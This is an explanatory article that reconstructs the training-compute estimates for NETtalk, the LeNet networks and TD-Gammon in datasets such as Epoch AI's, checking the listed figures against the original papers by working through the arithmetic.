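# NETtalk, LeNet and TD-Gammon in datasets of AI training compute

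## How the datasets record early neural networks

NETtalk, LeNet and TD-Gammon are neural networks from the late 1980s and the 1990s. NETtalk (1987) turned written English into speech sounds, LeNet (1989 and 1998) read handwritten digits, and TD-Gammon (1992) played backgammon. All three appear in datasets that researchers use to measure how the computation behind artificial intelligence has grown since the 1950s. Those datasets give a model a figure for its training compute: the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, counting only the final training run. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as one addition or one multiplication. (The similar-looking "FLOPS" often means operations per second, a speed. FLOP here is always a quantity.)

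Training compute figures for networks as old as NETtalk, LeNet and TD-Gammon are usually estimates made decades later from the descriptions in the original papers. Their reliability depends on how the networks learned and on what the dataset compilers chose to count.

### Learning by backpropagation

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Training adjusts these weights, which are the network's parameters. In some designs, several connections share one parameter. Input units hold the data, output units hold the answer, and any units in between are called hidden units.

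Connectionism, the study of the mind through neural networks, lost ground after 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on the limits of early networks. *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning* (2024) credits its revival in the 1980s to networks with hidden layers, representations spread over many units, and backpropagation, a method for training the weights in every layer. Several people developed backpropagation independently. *Introduction to Engineering Mathematics and Analysis* (2023) lists versions from 1970, 1974, 1985 and 1986. The 1986 version, published by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, spread the method widely. That paper credits David Parker and Yann Le Cun with independent discoveries.

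Training starts from small random weights and repeats four steps:

1. **Forward pass.** The network receives an example at its input units and computes upward, layer by layer. Each unit multiplies every incoming signal by the weight on its connection, adds up the products, and puts the sum x through a curve that squeezes it between 0 and 1: y = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).
2. **Error.** The procedure compares the outputs y with the desired outputs d. The error is half the sum of the squared differences.
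3. **Backward pass.** For every weight, the procedure finds the slope of the error, meaning how fast the error would change if that weight changed. An output unit gets an error signal of (y − d) × y × (1 − y). That signal times the output of the sending unit is the slope for the weight between them. To carry on downward, the procedure multiplies the signals by the weights and sums them at each hidden unit, which then has an error signal of its own.
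4. **Weight update.** Each weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers the error.

Suppose an output unit produces 0.8 where the right answer is 1, and the unit feeding it outputs 0.5. The error signal is −0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.032, and the slope for the weight is −0.032 × 0.5 = −0.016. With a step size of 0.1, the weight rises by 0.0016, and training consists of a very large number of such adjustments.

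A program can update the weights after every example, or it can add up the slopes over the whole training set and update once, as Rumelhart and colleagues did. One run through the whole set is called a pass, or epoch, but a "forward pass" or "backward pass" covers only a single example.

One demonstration of backpropagation was a network that detects whether a row of six on-off inputs is symmetrical about its middle. No single input gives any evidence about symmetry, so a network without hidden units cannot do the task. Backpropagation found a solution with two hidden units after 1,425 passes through the 64 possible input patterns.

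### From 15 systems to more than 3,500

OpenAI published *AI and compute* in May 2018 to show how fast training compute had grown since AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. The article introduced the two estimation methods that later datasets adopted. OpenAI chose results that were fairly well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and were described in enough detail to make an estimate. A 2019 addendum extended the record back to the perceptron of 1959, and its chart includes NETtalk, TD-Gammon and LeNet-5, the 1998 version of LeNet. Where possible, OpenAI reimplemented the old models and used a program to count their operations. It left out expert systems, which attracted much of the investment in AI during those decades, because it was measuring only the compute used to train models.

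*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) counts only 15 systems in the original analysis and ten older papers in the addendum. Its own dataset has 123 "milestone" systems from 1952 to 2022, which the team found through literature reviews, historical accounts, earlier datasets, lists of highly cited papers and personal suggestions. To qualify, a paper had to describe a system that learns, report experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to meet at least one criterion for notability: more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, an important advance in performance, or deployment in a notable setting. Systems from 2020 onward were too recent for these criteria, so the team used its own judgment.

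They then removed systems with unusually little compute for their date. A system was dropped if the logarithm of its compute was more than two standard deviations below the average for systems published within a year and a half of it. They reported that this removed five of the 123 systems, often from novel domains such as poker. They had first picked these outliers by eye, then set the threshold to match.

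The dataset consists of well-known successes, so it is a poor guide to what a typical laboratory trained in a given year. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge a bias toward academic work, papers in English and systems that people regard as notable. They expect that less-cited papers would mostly describe experiments that used less compute.

The research group Epoch AI maintains the successor to this dataset. On June 13, 2026, Epoch AI had records of 3,545 models. It gives a compute figure for 1,429 of the 3,731 models in another of its counts, or 38 percent. Coverage of the early decades is thin. The June count included 215 models from before 2010 and 3,306 from later years, and the early ones came from textbooks and reviews, without a systematic search.

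A model enters the database if reliable documents show that it existed and mattered to machine learning, if it has a learning component, and if someone actually trained it. The Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first neural learning machines, therefore gets in although it has no paper of its own. A theoretical work on the same kind of system does not, because it reports no trained model. Since July 2025 the documentation has covered every model in the database, and "notable" has become a label that some of them carry. To earn it, a model must meet one of these criteria:

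- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1 percent of the cost of the most expensive model to date if that is more
- more than a million monthly users
- state-of-the-art performance, normally on a recognized benchmark
- historical significance
- comparable importance in the judgment of Epoch's staff

Epoch AI's pages give different citation thresholds for including a model in the database. The front page gives 1,000, the number that Sevilla and colleagues had used, while the documentation gives 5,000 and repeats it in a worked example. The higher number is the better guide to present practice, since the front page refers readers to the documentation for the criteria, but Epoch AI's log of changes to the documentation doesn't mention a change in the threshold. The difference matters little for networks of the 1980s and 1990s, because a model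 can qualify by historical significance alone, even if it performed worse than rival methods at the time.

### Counting the operations

For a network whose layers are all in ordinary use during training, Epoch AI estimates training compute with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 2 × connections × 3 × examples × passes

The 2 counts the operations for each connection in the forward pass, which are one multiplication (the signal by the weight) and one addition (the product to the receiving unit's sum). The formula leaves out the few operations per unit that the squeezing curve adds, because connections usually far outnumber units.

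The 3 stands for one forward pass plus a backward pass that takes about twice as many operations. The backward pass does two calculations for each connection. One multiplies the error signal by the sending unit's output and adds the result to a running total, which gives the slope for the weight. The other multiplies the error signal by the weight and adds the result to a sum at the sending unit, which carries the error down a layer. That makes four operations per connection, compared with two in the forward pass, and six in all. *Learning sets of filters using back-propagation* (Plaut and Hinton, 1987) similarly described the backward pass as needing the same order of computation as the forward pass, in proportion to the number of connections.

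A small network with 10 input units, 5 hidden units and 2 output units has 10 × 5 + 5 × 2 = 60 connections if every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. A forward pass takes 120 FLOP, and forward and backward passes together take 360. With 1,000 examples, one pass through the training set takes 360,000 FLOP, and 20 passes take 7.2 million. Training the symmetry detector of 1986 took nearly the same amount. It had 14 connections, not counting the adjustable thresholds on its units, and was trained on 64 examples for 1,425 passes, which gives 2 × 14 × 3 × 64 × 1,425, or about 7.7 million FLOP.

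Some networks never train on the same example twice. Plaut and Hinton trained one to tell rising tones from level ones in noisy artificial sound patterns, and generated a new pattern every time. For such a network, "examples × passes" is the number of examples shown. Theirs had 54 input units, 24 hidden units and 2 output units, giving 1,344 connections, and was trained on 10,000 blocks of 25 patterns. The formula gives about 2 billion FLOP. The examples for TD-Gammon, which generated its training data by playing against itself, need to be counted the same way.

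The formula counts connections because each one requires arithmetic, even if it shares a parameter with others. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* notes that using twice the number of parameters works equally well for many networks but fails when connections share parameters, as they do in LeNet.

Hobbhahn and Sevilla's *What's the backward-forward FLOP ratio for neural networks?* (2021) puts the computation in a backward pass at one to three times that in a forward pass, so the factor of 3 could be anywhere from 2 to 4. The first layer of connections lowers the ratio because the program doesn't need to propagate the error back to the input units. Weight updates raise the ratio by adding two operations per weight, which hardly matters if the program updates once per pass through the data but matters a good deal if it updates after every example.

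Both effects are large in small, shallow networks. In the 60-connection network, 50 connections are in the first layer. An exact count of the multiplications and additions along connections, with weights updated only once per pass, gives about 5.2 million FLOP. If the program updates the weights after every example, the total is about 7.6 million. The standard estimate of 7.2 million falls between the two. At the extremes of Hobbhahn and Sevilla's range, the formula is off by at most a factor of 1.5, so a large error in an old entry is much more likely to come from a wrong number of examples or passes.

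The alternative is to estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the training time by the number of chips, their peak speed, and the share of that speed the training run achieved. This share, called the utilization, is rarely known, so OpenAI assumed 33 percent for GPUs and 17 percent for CPUs. When a paper gives enough detail to use both methods, the results can agree well. For AlexNet, OpenAI got about 500 quadrillion operations from the hardware and 470 quadrillion from counting them.

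Old papers seldom allow that check, because computer designs varied more and many authors left out details of their machines. A description of the network, the size of its training set and the number of passes are often enough to count the operations. Epoch AI therefore prefers counting for models of any age whenever a paper permits it. It records integer operations where an older system used those instead of floating-point ones.

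### What an entry omits, and how precise it is

Researchers usually train a network many times. Some runs fail, and others help them choose the number of hidden units or the step size. Sevilla and colleagues counted only the final run, because papers often do not report the others. Plaut and Hinton do report an earlier run. They first trained their tone detector on a fixed set of 1,000 patterns, found that it did poorly on new ones, and started again with fresh patterns. The 2 billion FLOP above exclude that first attempt. An entry of this kind approximates the compute needed to train the finished network again with every design choice settled. The research that led to the network may have used many times more.

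Epoch AI also attaches a confidence label to its records. "Confident" means that the true value should lie within a factor of 3 of the recorded one, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 30. Since June 2024 these have been 90 percent intervals. The range for a "Confident" value of 7.2 million FLOP runs from 2.4 million to 21.6 million, and the two ends of a "Speculative" range are almost a thousandfold apart. Each record gets a single label for its compute, parameter count and dataset size, based on whichever is least certain.

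Epoch labels a compute estimate "Confident" if it needs no assumptions, even if the paper gave no compute figure. A detailed paper from 1987 can therefore get a better label than one from 2023 that leaves out key details. GPT-4 is labeled "Speculative" because Epoch had to infer its compute from secondhand reports. Many records also include notes showing the arithmetic, so readers can redo it.

The earlier datasets stated their precision more loosely. Sevilla and colleagues expected most of their estimates, for systems of every period, to be right within a factor of about two. They based this margin on a comparison of the two methods for a few papers. OpenAI aimed for a factor of two to three for systems after 2012, but only a factor of ten for earlier ones. OpenAI's margin is safer for an early network whose paper omits the number of examples or passes, because an error in guessing either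 number changes the total by the same factor.

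## NETtalk and LeNet: networks trained on fixed sets of examples

The NETtalk and LeNet networks were trained by going through fixed sets of examples many times. The original papers give nearly every number needed for the counting formula, so readers can check Epoch AI's compute figures by recalculating them. For most entries, the recalculated figure is close to the listed one. The main exception is the earliest LeNet, from 1989, where the two differ by a factor of about 23.

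### How NETtalk read text

English spelling is a poor guide to pronunciation, since the "a" is long in "brave" and "gave" but not in "have". Commercial speech systems of the 1980s, such as DECtalk, stored the pronunciation of common and irregular words and applied hand-written rules to the rest. In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) trained a network on examples instead.

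NETtalk took in seven letters at a time and produced the sound of the middle one. When the middle letter was the "c" in "a cat", the right output was /k/. The text then moved along by one letter. The three letters on either side gave some context, which the network needed to tell a hard "c" from a soft one. Silent letters had their own symbol, so the five letters of "phone" matched five output symbols, /f-on-/. Every letter therefore counts as one training example.

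Each of the seven positions had 29 input units, one for each letter of the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries, for a total of 203. Only one unit in each group was on at a time. The standard network had 80 hidden units and 26 output units. Twenty-one of the output units stood for features of speech, such as whether the vocal cords vibrate, and the other five stood for stress and syllable boundaries. Each phoneme, or elementary speech sound, had its own pattern of features, and the program picked the phoneme whose pattern was closest to the output. DECtalk's synthesizer could then turn the phonemes into speech.

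Sejnowski and Rosenberg used two training texts. One was a transcription of 1,024 words of informal speech by a child in first grade. The other was a pocket dictionary of 20,012 words, from which they also took the 1,000 most common words as a smaller training set. The accuracy they reported depends a good deal on which words they tested:

| Training | Test words | Phonemes correct |
|---|---|---|
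| Child's speech, 50 passes | The same 1,024 words | 95% |
| Child's speech | The next 439 words from the same child | 78% |
| 1,000 common words, 120 hidden units | The same 1,000 words | 98% |
| 1,000 common words, 120 hidden units | Whole dictionary | 77% |
| The same network after five passes through the dictionary | Whole dictionary | 90% |

These scores are for single phonemes. At 90 percent per phoneme, the network would get a seven-letter word entirely right less than half the time if errors were independent. The 90 percent was also measured on words the network had trained on. A description of the dictionary data hosted by ibiblio reports a test on new words from Sejnowski's later, unpublished work. A network with an 11-letter window was trained on 18,000 of the words and got 92 percent of phonemes right on the remaining 2,000.

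The network couldn't have simply memorized the dictionary. Sejnowski and Rosenberg added random errors to the weights and found that about four bits of precision per weight were enough, which puts the network at roughly 80,000 bits, compared with nearly 2 million for the dictionary. Hidden units helped the network use context. Without them, accuracy on the 1,000 common words leveled off at 82 percent.

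### Rebuilding the NETtalk figures

The paper gives a total of 18,629 weights for the standard network. There are 203 × 80 = 16,240 connections between the input and hidden layers and 80 × 26 = 2,080 between the hidden and output layers. The remaining 309 equal one adjustable threshold for each of the network's 309 units. The total must therefore include thresholds for the 203 input units, which would have no effect because the text alone sets those units' values. These 203 thresholds are about 1 percent of the total, too few to matter for a compute estimate.

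Epoch AI lists 28 billion FLOP each for the transcription and dictionary versions of NETtalk, which have separate entries. For 18,629 weights, the formula gives 2 × 18,629 × 3, or about 112,000 FLOP per letter. The listed total therefore corresponds to about 250,000 letter presentations.

That fits the child's speech well. Fifty passes through 1,024 words make 51,200 words, which works out to 4.9 presentations per word. The paper does not give the number of letters in the text, but about four letters per word is plausible for a young child, and the symbol between words adds another position.

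The computer's speed supports the same figure. A network with 10,000 weights processed about two letters per second during training on a VAX 11/780 minicomputer. If the time per letter grew in proportion to the number of weights, the standard network would have needed 2.7 days to process 250,000 letters. Sejnowski and Rosenberg wrote that they could train a network with a seven-letter window "in a few days".

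The dictionary entry is harder to reproduce. Five passes through 20,012 words cover about 100,000 words, so 250,000 presentations would mean only two and a half letters per word. At a more realistic seven letters, the run would have taken about 700,000 presentations. It also used the larger network, with 120 hidden units and about 27,800 weights by the same method of counting. The formula then gives about 117 billion FLOP, four times the listed value, without counting the earlier training on the 1,000 common words.

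The listed value fits a different run in the paper. The standard network reached 95 percent accuracy on the 1,000 common words after 55 passes, or 55,000 word presentations. At 4.5 letters per word, that is again about 250,000 letters. If the "dictionary" entry refers to this run, 28 billion FLOP is a reasonable estimate. Pairing that figure with the 90 percent accuracy on the full dictionary would still be a mistake.

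All of these totals assume that the program did the arithmetic for every connection, although 196 of the 203 inputs were zero at any moment. Skipping the zeros would have required only about a seventh of the operations. Sejnowski and Rosenberg's simulator probably did not skip them, since they gave its speed in terms of a network's total number of weights. It did send an error backward only if an output was off by more than 0.1, so it would have needed fewer backward calculations as the network improved. This can lower the estimate by at most a factor of three, because the forward passes alone would have taken a third of the listed total.

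### Convolution and shared weights

LeNet is a family of networks that Yann LeCun (spelled "Le Cun" in some early papers) and his colleagues developed at AT&T Bell Laboratories. Many connections in these networks share the same weight, whereas every connection in NETtalk had its own. *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) described the first of these networks to be trained entirely by backpropagation, which read digits from envelopes.

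Its input was a grayscale image of 16 by 16 pixels. Each unit in the first hidden layer received signals only from a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, so it had 25 incoming connections plus a threshold. Sixty-four such units, arranged in an 8 by 8 grid, covered the whole image with overlapping patches. They all used the same 25 weights, so they responded to the same small pattern, such as part of a stroke, in different places. This kind of grid is called a feature map, and applying one small set of weights across an image is called convolution.

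A pattern that helps identify a digit in one part of an image is likely to help in other parts too. Sharing weights lets the network learn that pattern once. It also leaves fewer parameters to fit, which makes the network more likely to do well on digits outside its training set.

Sharing weights saves very little arithmetic, however. The 64 units in a feature map still have 64 × 25 = 1,600 connections to compute, not counting thresholds. Only the weight update takes less computation, because there are 25 weights to change instead of 1,600.

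The zip-code network had 12 feature maps in its first hidden layer and 12 smaller ones in its second. Each unit in the second layer drew on patches from eight of the first layer's maps. A third hidden layer of 30 units and an output layer of ten, one per digit, had no shared weights. The web demonstration *LeCun 1989 CNN* lists the parameters of each layer, and the connections follow from the layout:

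| Layer | Units | Connections, with thresholds | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature maps | 768 | 19,968 | 1,068 |
| Second feature maps | 192 | 38,592 | 2,592 |
| Third hidden layer | 30 | 5,790 | 5,790 |
| Output | 10 | 310 | 310 |
| Total | 1,000 | 64,660 | 9,760 |

The two layers of feature maps have 91 percent of the connections but only 38 percent of the parameters. They would have fewer parameters if the units in each map shared one threshold.

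### From zip codes to bank checks

The digits came from mail passing through the post office in Buffalo, New York. LeCun and colleagues used 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing. After 23 passes through the training digits, the network misclassified 0.14 percent of them and 5.0 percent of the test digits.

Within months, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues presented a second network in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* at the 1989 Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NIPS). They used a pruning method called Optimal Brain Damage to derive it from an architecture with four times as many parameters. The new network had only 2,578 parameters but 98,442 connections, about 50% more connections than the zip-code network.

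Much of that difference comes from the first hidden layer, which had four feature maps of 576 units each. The units in each map shared the same 25 weights and threshold, so the layer had 59,904 connections but only 104 parameters. Each layer of feature maps fed into a layer that averaged neighboring units in groups of four, halving the maps' width and height. This made the network less sensitive to small shifts and distortions in the digits.

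The team added printed digits to the handwritten ones, making a training set of 9,840 digits, and trained the network for 30 passes. The error rate on the test set was 3.4 percent, but that set included 700 printed digits, all of which the network classified correctly. The error rate on handwritten digits alone was therefore about 4.6 percent, slightly below the zip-code network's 5.0 percent.

When sorting mail, it can be better to pass an unclear digit to a person than to guess. The NIPS network could reduce its error rate on handwritten digits to 1 percent by rejecting 9 percent of the digits. That result is somewhat optimistic, because the team had used the test set to choose the rejection thresholds. About half of the errors came from digits that an earlier step had separated badly from their neighbors, and another quarter came from wrong labels.

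LeNet-5, with about 60,000 parameters and 341,000 connections, was larger than NETtalk and was trained on far more data. In *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (1998), LeCun, Bottou and colleagues trained it on 60,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a collection that became a standard test for image recognition. After 20 passes through the training set, it misread 0.95 percent of 10,000 test digits. Adding artificially distorted copies of the training images reduced this to 0.8 percent. The team showed the network the same total number of images in both cases, so the better result took about the same amount of training compute.

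The 1998 paper also describes a commercial system for reading bank checks, which processed several million checks a day. It used convolutional networks to recognize characters and other components to find the amount on a check and divide it into characters. The compute entry for LeNet-5 covers only the digit recognizer, not the training of the whole system.

### Checking the LeNet entries

The table below applies the counting formula to each LeNet network, once with connections and once with parameters. Epoch AI lists the zip-code network as "Zip CNN" and the NIPS network as "Handwritten Digit Recognition System".

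| Network | Images × passes | FLOP, from connections | FLOP, from parameters | FLOP, listed by Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zip-code network | 7,291 × 23 | 65 billion | 9.8 billion | 1.5 trillion |
| NIPS network | 9,840 × 30 | 174 billion | 4.6 billion | 180 billion |
| LeNet-5 | 60,000 × 20 | 2.5 trillion | 0.43 trillion | 2.8 trillion |

For the NIPS network and LeNet-5, the count from connections is close to the listed value. The gap for LeNet-5 is about 14 percent, much less than the uncertainty in the formula.

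Using parameter counts would make the estimate for LeNet-5 too low by a factor of about six, and the estimate for the NIPS network too low by a factor of 38. It would also put the two 1989 networks in the wrong order. The NIPS network has about a quarter of the zip-code network's parameters, but took more than two and a half times as much arithmetic to train. No single correction factor would fix this, because the amount of weight sharing varies so much between designs.

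The training compute listed for the zip-code network does not match either method. The network has 64,660 connections, so one image takes about 388,000 FLOP. Training made 23 passes through 7,291 images, or 167,693 presentations, which comes to 65 billion FLOP. The listed figure of 1.5 trillion is about 23 times higher. The paper gives the size of the network, the number of images and the number of passes, yet a difference that large would fall within the stated range only if the entry had Epoch's loosest confidence label, "Speculative".

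The training method accounts for little of the gap. LeCun and colleagues used a version of backpropagation that also estimates how quickly the gradients change. Doing this for every image would have added roughly as much compute as another backward pass, bringing the total to about 108 billion FLOP, still far below 1.5 trillion.

Training times also favor the lower figure. The zip-code network trained for three days on a Sun-4/260 workstation, which would have had to average 5.8 million FLOP per second to complete 1.5 trillion. The NIPS network took about three days on a newer Sun workstation, the SPARCstation 1, and its 174 billion FLOP come to only 0.67 million per second. The older machine would therefore have had to run almost nine times as fast as the newer one on very similar work. If the total was 65 billion FLOP, the older machine averaged 0.25 million per second, which is much more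 plausible.

The listed figure is 23 times the calculated one, which matches the number of passes, so the entry's arithmetic is worth checking. Counting the passes twice would produce 1.5 trillion, but so might other mistakes or assumptions, and Epoch AI's table of compute figures doesn't show how it reached the number.

The difference also affects which models set records, meaning that they used more training compute than any earlier model in the dataset. Epoch AI dates the NIPS network to November 27, 1989, and the zip-code network to December 1. The zip-code network exceeds the NIPS network's 180 billion FLOP by a factor of eight if its own figure is 1.5 trillion, but doesn't set a record if its figure is 65 billion.

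## TD-Gammon: a network trained by playing itself

TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM, learned from games in which its network played both sides. NETtalk and the LeNet networks learned from examples labeled with the right answers, but the only outside information TD-Gammon received about the quality of its play was who had won. Playing the games took far more arithmetic than learning from them, so the compute estimate depends on whether the play counts as training.

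### How the program chose its moves

Backgammon players roll dice to race their 15 checkers around a board of 24 points. The first to take all their checkers off the board wins, and the win counts double, as a "gammon", if the opponent has not yet taken any off. A player can also hit a lone opposing checker, sending it back to the far end of the board, or block opposing checkers by occupying several points in a row.

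A backgammon turn has 21 possible dice rolls, with about 20 legal plays for each, so it can go in several hundred ways. Tesauro (1995) explained in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* that this made deep search impractical. TD-Gammon instead relied on a neural network with one hidden layer, which evaluated positions directly.

In its simplest form, the network estimated White's chance of winning from a given position. After each roll, the program ran the network on every position it could legally reach and chose the one with the highest estimate if it was White's turn, or the lowest if it was Black's. The full system had four outputs, one each for a normal win and a gammon by each side, and chose the play with the best expected result.

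In *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, Tesauro (1992) first gave the network only the raw board position, with no advice about strategy. Each side had four input units for each of the 24 points, to show how many of its checkers were there. Six more units recorded the checkers on the bar (where hit checkers wait), the checkers already off the board, and whose turn it was, for a total of 198 inputs.

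The network's estimates were often off by about 10 percentage points, while the gap between the best play and a slightly worse one is usually one percentage point or less. The program could still choose well because the positions it compared were nearly alike, so the network overrated or underrated all of them by similar amounts. The errors largely canceled out in the comparison.

### Learning from the next estimate

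The training method, called TD(λ), came from Sutton (1988). It is a form of temporal-difference learning, which corrects each prediction by comparing it with the next one. If the network gives White a 50 percent chance and then, one move later, 56 percent, the first estimate was probably too low. After each move, the program changed the weights by this rule:

Δw = α × (Pₜ₊₁ − Pₜ) × [∇Pₜ + λ∇Pₜ₋₁ + λ²∇Pₜ₋₂ + … + λᵗ⁻¹∇P₁]

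- Δw is the change in the weights.
- α is the step size, which Tesauro set at 0.1.
- Pₜ is the estimate for the position at step t, and Pₜ₊₁ the estimate one move later.
- ∇Pₜ is the slope of the estimate for each weight, which backpropagation supplies.
- λ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how strongly the correction applies to earlier positions. Tesauro used 0.7.

Suppose the third position of a game has an estimate of 0.50. White rolls, and the best available play leads to a position with an estimate of 0.56. For one weight, let the slope be 0.2 at the third position and 0.1 at each of the two before it. The sum in brackets is 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.49 × 0.1 = 0.319, so the weight rises by 0.1 × 0.06 × 0.319, or about 0.0019. The other weights change by the same rule. The changes raise the estimate for the position White has just left and, by less, the estimates for the two earlier positions.

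At the end of the game, the actual result (1 if White won, 0 if Black did) replaces the next estimate. With λ at 0.7, a correction has only about 3 percent of its strength ten moves back. The result therefore affects the estimates for opening positions mainly through the estimates in between, over many games.

Nobody had proved that this would work for a network with hidden units, let alone one whose own choices determined which positions it saw. With random starting weights, games could last hundreds or thousands of moves. Tesauro tried training on whole games mainly as a baseline for more sensible approaches, and was surprised by how much the network learned.

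### From the raw board to master level

The best raw-board network had 40 hidden units and trained on 200,000 games. It won 66.2 percent of its games against Gammontool, a Sun Microsystems program that played at the level of a typical commercial program. Tesauro also trained networks with the same inputs on more than 15,000 positions for which a human expert had marked the best move. The best of these won 59.4 percent of its games against Gammontool and 45 percent of 10,000 games against the self-taught network. Boyan (1992) implemented the method independently and confirmed Tesauro's results.

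The raw-board network was about as strong as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had won the backgammon championship at the 1989 Computer Olympiad. Neurogammon's inputs included hand-designed features for concepts that matter to experts, such as the strength of a blockade. Tesauro added these features to the self-taught networks to create TD-Gammon 1.0. The table combines his figures with those in *Applications and Case Studies*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning.

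| Version | Hidden units | Games of self-play | Expert features | Search depth | Result against human masters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw board ("0.0") | 40 | 200,000 | No | 1 | None reported |
| 1.0 | 80 | 300,000 | Yes | 1 | Lost by 13 points over 51 games |
| 2.0 | 40 | 800,000 | Yes | 2 | Lost by 7 points over 38 games |
| 2.1 | 80 | 1,500,000 | Yes | 2 | Lost by 1 point over 40 games |
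| 3.0 | 80 or 160 | 1,500,000 | Yes | 3 | Won by 6 points over 20 games |

Two of these entries are uncertain. Sutton and Barto give 300,000 games for the raw-board network, but Tesauro gives 200,000. For version 3.0, Sutton and Barto give 80 hidden units in one place and 160 in another.

At a search depth of 1, the program looked only at the positions it could reach immediately. At depth 2, it took the four or five most promising plays and also considered the opponent's possible rolls and replies. This search made the program stronger, but it affected only play after training and left the learning unchanged, so it doesn't belong in a figure for training compute. According to the abstract of Tesauro's *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002), the network's judgment rivaled that of human experts without lookahead, and a shallow search improved it further.

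TD-Gammon's results against masters improved from version to version, but backgammon involves so much luck that a few dozen games are a small sample. In the 40 games against version 2.1, the former world champion Bill Robertie was behind until the last game. The program's effect on expert play is better evidence of its strength. For 30 years, nearly all experts had opened with the same risky move after a roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1. TD-Gammon's analysis favored a different move, which a few top players tried with success. By 1995, the old move had almost vanished from tournaments.

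### What counts as training

Epoch AI lists TD-Gammon under May 1992 with 18 trillion FLOP. Reproducing that figure requires the size of the network. The shorter conference version of *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* describes a network with 80 hidden units, "over 25,000 weights" and more than 300,000 training games. Multiplying 198 inputs by 80 hidden units gives an estimate of about 16,000 weights for version 1.0, but this leaves out the inputs for the expert features.

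Tesauro put the length of a game between competent players at 50 to 60 moves, counting each side's moves separately. At 60 moves, 300,000 games contain 18 million positions to learn from. The usual counting rule allows six operations per weight for each of them:

6 × 25,000 × 18 million = 2.7 trillion FLOP

Before each move, however, the program also had to evaluate about 20 candidate positions. Each evaluation is a forward pass, with two operations per weight:

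2 × 25,000 × 20 × 18 million = 18 trillion FLOP

The second result equals Epoch AI's figure. Applied to three of the versions, the two calculations give:

| Version | Weights | Learning (trillion FLOP) | Evaluating moves (trillion FLOP) | Total (trillion FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw board | 8,000 | 0.6 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| 1.0 | 25,000 | 2.7 | 18 | 21 |
| 2.1 | 25,000 | 13.5 | 90 | 104 |

The weights for version 2.1 are an assumption, based on its having as many hidden units as version 1.0.

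Epoch AI's entry therefore most likely describes version 1.0, which also fits the date. But its table doesn't show how the figure was calculated, and learning alone in version 2.1 would come to 13.5 trillion, which is also close. OpenAI's chart specifies version 2.1. Treating the two datasets' TD-Gammon points as the same training run could therefore confuse runs that differ by a factor of five in the number of games. Such a mistake could go unnoticed because OpenAI allows a margin of a factor of ten for early systems.

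Evaluating the moves should count as training compute, because without it there would have been no games to learn from, and anyone repeating the training would have to do it again. Including it brings TD-Gammon's total to 18 trillion FLOP, about six times as much as LeNet-5 used six years later. If only the learning were counted, the two totals would be almost equal.

The rule of six operations per weight is also too low for TD(λ). A program that applies the method directly keeps four running sums of past gradients for every weight, one for each output. This takes about 22 operations per weight, which would raise the compute for learning in version 1.0 to about 10 trillion FLOP and the total to 28 trillion. The very long games at the start matter much less, since even 300 games of 1,000 moves each would add less than 2 percent to the number of positions.

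### Why did self-play work?

Tesauro attributed part of TD-Gammon's success to backgammon itself. The dice lead the program into varied positions, whereas a program that learns a game without chance by playing itself can settle into a narrow style that works only against itself. Backgammon games also end eventually even if both sides play at random, so the network always gets a result to learn from. Small changes in a position usually change the chance of winning only slightly, which makes that chance easier for a network to learn.

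In the late 1990s, Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair trained a backgammon network of about 4,000 weights by simple hill-climbing, without backpropagation or temporal differences. Their "champion" network started with all its weights at zero. In each round they made a challenger by adding random noise to the champion's weights, and the two played a few games. If the challenger won clearly, they moved the champion's weights 5 percent of the way toward the challenger's. After 100,000 rounds, the champion won about 40 percent of its games against Pubeval, a public benchmark program that Tesauro had written. Pollack and Blair concluded that TD-Gammon succeeded mostly because of the nature of backgammon and the setup of self-play, and less because of its learning method.

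Tesauro replied in 1998 that his 1992 networks did substantially better against Pubeval. He suggested that hill-climbing had found only a linear strategy, one that gives each feature of a position a fixed value regardless of the rest of the board. Because Pubeval is also linear, such a strategy can do fairly well against it. His 1995 account fits this explanation. In the first few thousand games, TD-Gammon's networks learned simple linear ideas, such as that exposed checkers are bad, and already played better than a typical human beginner. They learned only later that the value of holding a point depends on where the other checkers are.

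The hill-climbing result is good evidence that backgammon is well suited to self-play, but only weak evidence that the learning method was unimportant, because TD-Gammon became famous for playing at a far higher level than Pollack and Blair reached. The result also doesn't set a limit on methods that work by trial and selection, since *GP-Gammon* (2005) reports an evolved program that won 58 percent of 1,000 games against Pubeval.

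The dispute also affects how much of TD-Gammon's success can be attributed to compute. Within Tesauro's method, more compute went with better play. Networks with more hidden units played better but needed more training games, from 50,000 for the smallest networks to 200,000 for the one with 40 hidden units. Each game also took longer to compute, so training time grew roughly with the square of the number of weights, from several hours to two weeks on an IBM workstation. The improvement from the raw-board network to version 1.0 is harder to interpret, because Tesauro added the expert features, doubled the hidden units and extended the training at the same time.

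The link between compute and playing strength is much looser across methods. If Pollack and Blair's networks played four games in each round, they played a total of 400,000 games. At 60 moves a game and 20 candidate plays a move, that comes to about 3.8 trillion FLOP, close to the 4.4 trillion for Tesauro's raw-board network. Yet Pollack and Blair's method produced a player that lost to Pubeval more often than it won, while Tesauro's produced a player equal to a computer champion.

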